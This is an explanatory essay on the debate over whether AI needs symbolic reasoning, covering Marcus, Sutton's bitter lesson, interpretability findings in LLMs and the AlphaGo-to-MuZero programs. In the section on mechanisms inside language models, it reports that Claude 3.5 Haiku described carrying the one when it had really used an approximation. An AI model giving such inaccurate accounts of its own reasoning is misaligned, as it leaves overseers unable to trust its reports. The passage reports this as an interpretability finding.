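Lake and Baroni's study is a more direct test, because they also trained a neural network on invented languages like the one they taught to people. The network was an ordinary design of the kind used in LLMs, with no symbolic parts. They gave it a new language in each of 100,000 exercises. Each time, it saw a few examples and had to interpret new combinations of the same words, so memorising a language didn't help and only the skill of combining words carried over.

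When the researchers set up the network to mimic the variation in human answers, it gave the rule-following answer to new exercises 82.4% of the time, about as often as people did, and made some of the same kinds of mistake. On a standard test of combining familiar words in new ways, its error rate was below 1%, while a network of the same design with ordinary training did far worse.

However, the network failed every time the correct answer was longer than any in its training, and it also failed on new, more complicated sentence structures. People who can repeat an action three times have no trouble repeating it nine times. So training gave the network one part of what Fodor and Pylyshyn described, the ability to combine known parts in new ways, but not to extend a pattern indefinitely. The researchers also generated the exercises from explicit rules, so symbolic methods had a role in training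 even though the finished network contained none.

### Symbol-like mechanisms inside language models

Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied binding in LLMs in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). If a text says that Alice lives in Paris and Bob in Bangkok, the LLM has to connect each person with the right city. The researchers found that the LLM adds matching patterns of numbers to its internal records of Alice and Paris, and a different matching pair to those of Bob and Bangkok. When they swapped the patterns, the LLM answered that Alice lived in Bangkok. The patterns therefore work much like bindings in a computer program, although nobody designed them.

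Yukang Yang, Declan Campbell and colleagues went further in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave LLMs the kind of pattern that the infants had heard, ABB or ABA, made of arbitrary pieces of text. They identified three stages in the network:

1. Early parts of the network convert each item into something like a variable, A or B, according to how it relates to the others.
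2. Middle parts use the earlier examples to predict which variable comes next.
3. Later parts look up which item currently stands for that variable, and the LLM outputs it.

This is close to the sequence Marcus describes, with a variable, an operation on it and a binding that supplies its value. The network learned all of it by training to predict text.

Other mechanisms inside LLMs are less tidy. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer, while another computed its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described carrying the one, the standard school method. It had actually used an approximation that isn't guaranteed to extend to numbers with 50 digits.

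These findings cast doubt on the strong form of the fourth premise, that more scale and data won't supply symbolic operations. In 2022 Marcus sorted systems into three groups: those with symbol manipulation built in, those that can learn it and those that can't. He put the networks of the time in the last group, with some caveats. Some LLMs now seem able to learn it, at least for simple patterns and bindings. It is still unclear whether they can learn to carry out operations of any length as reliably as a program does, and none of the mechanisms found so far comes close.

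### Learned or built in

In the same essay, Marcus argues that a hybrid that learns its symbolic abilities is still a hybrid, and that nobody has ever denied that a system might learn to manipulate symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn similarly argued in 1988 that if a network handled symbols by rules, it would, like a chip, just be another way of running a symbolic system.

This makes the conclusion much safer but much less interesting. The claim is now that a generally intelligent system must be able to do something like binding variables and applying rules, wherever that ability comes from. Most people who work on neural networks could agree. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who has often criticised hybrids, wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning that everyone in the field accepts symbol manipulation as necessary for human-like AI, though they expect networks to learn it.

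The disputed claim is that engineers have to add the symbolic operations themselves. Marcus gives two arguments for this, or at least for some built-in basis for them. The first is that infants generalise abstract patterns so early that the ability is probably innate. But engineers may not have to build in what evolution built into human brains, because machines can train on far more text than any child hears. The second is that built-in structure saves data and computing. This is often true, as the robot with the planner shows, but it is a reason to prefer hybrids, not proof that nothing else can work.

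The conclusion also leaves open whether the symbolic operations have to be inside the network. An LLM that writes and runs a program for the Tower of Hanoi overcomes unreliable execution without any change to its weights. Marcus counts such systems, including Claude Code, as hybrids, so the necessary symbolic part may just be access to an ordinary computer.

### What researchers think

Many AI researchers accept some form of the argument. In the AAAI survey, most of those who answered put the "minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques" needed for human-level reasoning at 50% or more, and 24.8% put it at 75% or more. Scientific American wrote that the vast majority of members had rejected the idea that neural networks alone would be enough, but the survey report's figures don't show how many did, because they combine those who chose zero with those who chose 25%.

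A percentage of techniques is also hard to interpret. Claude Code would be overwhelmingly symbolic by lines of code but overwhelmingly neural by computing used, so respondents who agreed about how to build a system could have given very different numbers.

Their other answers suggest that most wanted to combine learning with reasoning, but that many had a fairly loose idea of reasoning. Integrating the two was rated very important by 76.9%, but only 37.4% thought that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, and only 23.7% thought that it must use a formal system and solver.

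In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. That answer fits Marcus's view, but it also fits LeCun's view that networks need new designs and not just more scale. Sublime (2025) argues in *The AI Race* that deep neural networks are a poor basis for general intelligence, based on the limitations of three families of modern AI. Such arguments are strongest against the designs that exist when someone makes them, and the survey respondents were judging models from early 2025 or before.

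The panel that commissioned the survey listed among its research challenges the open question of how far symbolic reasoning will be necessary, or sufficient, to overcome the limitations of LLMs.

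## The argument that general methods overtake built-in structure

Many of Marcus's opponents argue from history that the structure engineers build into a system helps for a while, then loses to simpler methods with more computing power. This argument doesn't depend on neural networks already following rules perfectly. Richard Sutton made it in a short essay that supporters of neural networks often cite.

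### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looks back over 70 years of AI research. The argument has four steps:

1. Computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have today's amount, and with a fixed amount, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program.
2. Two methods, search and learning, keep improving as computing grows. Search can examine more possibilities, and learning can use more examples.
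3. Human knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off and the knowledge then gets in the way.
4. The breakthroughs therefore come from scaling up search and learning.

Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In the 1970s, some entrants in a speech recognition contest used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants that used statistical methods and far more computation. In vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features people had chosen.

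The argument depends mostly on its third step. Suppose program A contains chess knowledge worth 300 Elo points and gains 30 points whenever computing power doubles, while program B has no such knowledge but gains 80. B catches up after six doublings. If A also gained 80 points per doubling, it would stay 300 points ahead. So for general methods to overtake built-in knowledge, computing must get cheaper and the knowledge must also reduce how much a program gains from the extra computing power.

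Sutton gives two reasons why this happens. Building in knowledge complicates a program, which makes it less suited to general methods. It also takes up time that researchers could spend on those methods. Sutton concedes that knowledge and computing "need not run counter to each other", but thinks that in practice they tend to. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview published by Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years.

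Sutton told *Nature* in 2025 that his "bitter lesson" still applies to today's AI, and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

Google DeepMind's game programs are a good test of the lesson, because their developers removed human input in stages. For the first AlphaGo, they trained the policy network on experts' games and designed both extra inputs that described the board and small patterns that guided the quick games in its search. The extra inputs raised the network's accuracy at predicting experts' moves only from 55.7% to 57.0%, but Silver and colleagues found that small gains in accuracy made the program much stronger.

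In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the expert games, the designed inputs and the quick games. The new program, AlphaGo Zero, has one network, which starts with random weights and receives only the positions of the stones. It learns from games that the program plays against itself, by reducing the penalty

(z − v)² − Σ π · log p

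Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1) and v is the network's forecast of it. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the share of visits that the move received in the search. The full formula also discourages large weights. Suppose the network gives three moves the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search visits them 80, 19 and 1 times. Training then pushes the probabilities towards 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so this training improves the network, which improves the next search.

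After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The researchers then trained a larger network for 40 days and rated the programs at five seconds per move:

| Program | Human games and designed inputs | New learning method and network | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | yes | no | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | yes | no | 3,739 |
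| AlphaGo Master (2017) | yes | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | no | yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | no | yes | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Master is the fairest comparison for AlphaGo Zero because it has the same learning method and network design, but it started from human games and kept the hand-designed inputs and quick simulated games. AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating is 327 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 87% of games. It won a match with longer thinking times 89 to 11.

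The gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master is more than three times as large as the gap between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, although both Lee and Master used human knowledge of Go. Much of the larger gap probably came from better network design. In separate tests, a newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about another 600. Better general methods therefore helped more than removing the human input did.

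In another experiment, researchers trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It played better than the self-taught network at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaGo Zero still contained some knowledge of Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change who is winning, so the developers trained the network on all eight versions of each position. They also tuned the search settings for Go. AlphaZero, introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), used neither, and it played chess, shogi and Go with almost the same settings. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, it was the first program to be both general and strong.

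AlphaZero played a 100-game match against a leading program in each of three games. In Go, it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. In chess, it won 28 games against Stockfish 8, drew 72 and lost none. In shogi, it won 90 games against Elmo, drew two and lost eight.

Removing the symmetries probably did not in itself make AlphaZero stronger, since Go really does have them. But AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go, compared with 4.9 million for the version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for three days. More computing probably made up for the missing knowledge, as Sutton would expect.

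The chess result is less decisive. Stockfish uses many chess-specific shortcuts, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues thought that some of its techniques would probably have improved AlphaZero. Stockfish has since usually beaten Leela Chess Zero, an engine modelled on AlphaZero.

AlphaZero's search still used the rules of each game to work out the position after a move, the legal replies, and whether the game had ended. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three with neural networks. Their program, MuZero, calculates

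- s₀ = h(board), which turns the position into a grid of numbers;
- sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ), which predicts how the numbers change after move aₖ;
- (pₖ, vₖ) = f(sₖ), which gives move probabilities and a forecast of the result.

The numbers in MuZero's hidden state don't have to represent the pieces on the board, because training requires only that the model's predictions be accurate. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go.

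MuZero still relied on the rules in some ways. It received the list of legal moves in the actual position, and an ordinary program carried out the moves and determined the winner. The developers also built in a small piece of chess knowledge by letting the network see the last 100 positions instead of eight, so that it could predict draws correctly.

All the programs kept the search. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's network is rated 2,130 points lower than the full program, below even the 2015 program. Search matters less in some other tasks. MuZero beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari video games, but longer searches helped much less than in Go, and the network played well even without search.

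This sequence supports Sutton's view of human knowledge about how to play, but it is weaker evidence about general intelligence because the developers trained a separate network for each game. When Patel raised this, Sutton replied that the developers had never aimed for one agent across all games. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly accepts the bitter lesson that more computing makes knowledge of a field less useful, but holds that specialised systems can remain useful.

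### Hinton, LeCun and Lampinen on symbols

Sutton's essay criticises a way of doing research, while other critics think symbols are the wrong basis for intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton gave a talk in 2015 called "Aetherial Symbols", after the aether, a substance physicists once wrongly believed carried light. According to Marcus, Hinton ranked symbols among the greatest mistakes in the history of science. Also in 2015, Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio wrote in *Nature* that AI had to "replace rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors" (long lists of numbers).

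A neural network can represent "Ben" and "Benjamin" by similar lists of numbers, so what it learns about one name carries over to the other. A rule-based program treats the names as unrelated unless someone programs in the connection. The success of networks on images and language is strong evidence for this advantage, but it doesn't show that symbolic operations are unnecessary, because a network can also carry them out on its lists of numbers. Researchers have found variable-like mechanisms inside LLMs, for example. Hinton's view of what thoughts consist of is therefore compatible with Marcus's view of what a mind must be able to do with them.

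LeCun has said that neurosymbolic approaches are "incompatible" with neural-network learning. Neural networks learn by following gradients, which discrete symbols don't have, but DeepProbLog and similar methods get around this. LeCun accepts that human-like AI must manipulate symbols, provided that it learns to do so. He doesn't reject built-in structure in general either, as his proposed design for future AI has six modules, one of which is permanently fixed.

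Google DeepMind researcher Andrew Lampinen has a different objection. He sees formal systems such as Lean as "tools we learn how to use", according to The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols*. Systems like AlphaProof put an exact checker at the centre and use a neural network to assist it, which Lampinen thinks reverses how intelligence works. For him, symbols have meaning only because people use them and agree on what they stand for. Mathematicians make progress through the ideas behind their formulas, which tell them which of the countless valid steps are worth trying.

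The move from Lean to ordinary language at the 2025 olympiad fits this view, although the developers may have used proof checkers in training. Lampinen's comparison with people also supports hybrids, since human mathematicians depend heavily on notation, pencil and paper. Even if symbols are only tools, a generally intelligent system may still need them.

### Search and network design

Sutton's essay includes search among the general methods that overtake built-in structure. But searching through a tree of explicit moves is one of the oldest symbolic methods, and defenders of hybrids credit its success to the symbolic approach. Scientific American reports that many researchers think the essay downplays symbolic systems for this reason, and gives Stockfish as an example.

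Sutton's first example is Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion in 1997. Deep Blue had no neural network, learning played only a small part in it, and experts wrote the formula it used to evaluate positions. By most definitions it was a purely symbolic program. Its victory shows that a large search can beat more elaborate chess knowledge, which is a comparison between two kinds of symbolic program.

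The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, which points out that people also design neural networks. Image networks use convolution because their designers know that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks estimates that a network would need many orders of magnitude more computation to learn this itself. People also choose the layers and the training procedure, and label the examples. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to say that such systems succeed without human knowledge, because people still supply that knowledge in other ways.

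AlphaGo Zero supports Brooks to some extent, since its network design alone added over a thousand Elo points. But the developers took that design from image recognition, not from Go. It suits Go because the rules are the same everywhere on the board and depend on neighbouring points. It suits chess less well, because a queen can cross the whole board in one move, but AlphaZero still beat Stockfish. Sutton also accepts convolution as one of the few assumptions that modern vision networks keep. The newest TabPFN learned from millions of synthetic tables, but it also has some of the trees' advantages built in. The disagreement is therefore about how much structure to build in and how specific it should be.

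Brooks also objects to the energy and computing power that general methods require. In 2019 a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts for computing and a human brain about 20, and the growth of computing power on a single chip was slowing. Developers have since kept scaling up by using many more chips, so the slowdown has not stopped progress. Limits on energy and computing power are still a good reason to build knowledge into a system that has to run on a small robot. This is consistent with Sutton's argument, which concerns the long run.

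### Sutton's doubts about language models

People who expect larger LLMs to reach general intelligence often cite the bitter lesson, but Sutton doubts that LLMs are the right approach. He told Patel that they use massive amounts of computing but also put in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to eventually overtake LLMs, which would be another example of the bitter lesson.

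Sutton also thinks LLMs lack the basic ability to learn from experience by acting, seeing what happens and correcting their expectations. An LLM learns what a person would say next, which in his view isn't a prediction about the world, and it doesn't change its weights when something unexpected happens. Patel objected that developers can train an LLM further by trial, error and reward, as they did for olympiad problems. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning, whereas facts about the physical world have to come from experience. He added that starting from human knowledge is always possible and isn't necessarily bad, but has always turned out badly in practice.

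AlphaGo Master is a direct test of that last claim, since it started from human games, continued with self-play and ended up weaker than AlphaGo Zero. But Go is unusually well suited to learning from scratch. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself, and each had a clear result. A robot cannot practise surgery that many times, and a company sees the results only of the decisions it actually makes. Where experience is slow or expensive to gather, human knowledge may remain valuable much longer than it did in Go.

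If Sutton is right, the bitter lesson counts against today's LLMs as well as hand-built hybrids, so defenders of LLMs can't use it against Marcus without weakening their own case.

### Two meanings of "symbolic"

Much of this dispute comes from using "symbolic" in two senses. It can mean knowledge that people write into a system, such as Cyc's axioms or a formula for judging chess positions. It can also mean exact computation on explicit symbols, such as running a Python program, checking a proof or searching a tree of moves.

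When Sutton talks about symbolic methods, he usually means hand-written knowledge. He described the symbolic element to *Nature* as "more manually crafted", and in the interview with Patel he contrasted search and learning with "human-enabled systems like symbolic methods". Marcus usually includes exact computation too, and counts Python and AlphaGo's search as symbolic. The two can therefore disagree about hybrids while agreeing on many of the facts.

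| System | Knowledge from people | Exact computation |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | handwritten formula, removed in 2023 | search, kept |
| AlphaGo to AlphaZero | expert games, designed inputs and Go symmetries, removed | rules and search, kept |
| MuZero | almost none about how to play | search, kept; rules inside the search, replaced by a network |
| Cyc | over 25 million axioms, kept | logical inference, kept |
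| LLM with Python | mostly learned from text | interpreter, added |

The bitter lesson applies mainly to the middle column. In the game programs, developers removed human knowledge at every stage but kept the search, and the programs stayed as strong or became stronger.

Grammar is a similar case. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) accepts Sutton's history but attributes the failure of logical approaches to language to the labour of writing every grammar rule and dictionary entry by hand. Drawing conclusions from the finished rules took only computation. If LLMs can write the rules and entries, as they increasingly write Lean, that obstacle largely disappears, while the exact inference from the rules stays the same.

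A learned system can also acquire exact methods without anyone building them into its network. Sutton wants "agents that can discover like we can", and an agent that learned by trial and error when to write a program would fit that description. Griffiths and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that networks that combine ideas in new ways have trained on data that symbolic systems produced, including human language. In their view, symbols remain useful for describing what human thought achieves, while neural networks increasingly explain how brains approximate it. If so, symbols could matter a great deal for intelligence without engineers having to add them as a separate component.

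Sutton's argument may also apply to exact computation. MuZero replaced an exact simulator with a learned approximation without losing playing strength. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that symbolic reasoning became central because computing was scarce and people had to simplify. For example, traffic lights reduce a complicated junction to three signals, which saves drivers most of the reasoning. With more computing, a system could reason about the junction directly and might need fewer such simplifications.

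But MuZero could give up the exact rules without much extra computation, because AlphaZero already ran a large network for every position it searched. Other calculations take far less computation when done exactly. An LLM needed more than a million calls to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which a ten-line program solves in about a second. Cheaper computing doesn't remove that difference, because it makes the program cheaper to run too. A method that makes the best use of computing, as Sutton recommends, would therefore often use exact programs for such calculations.
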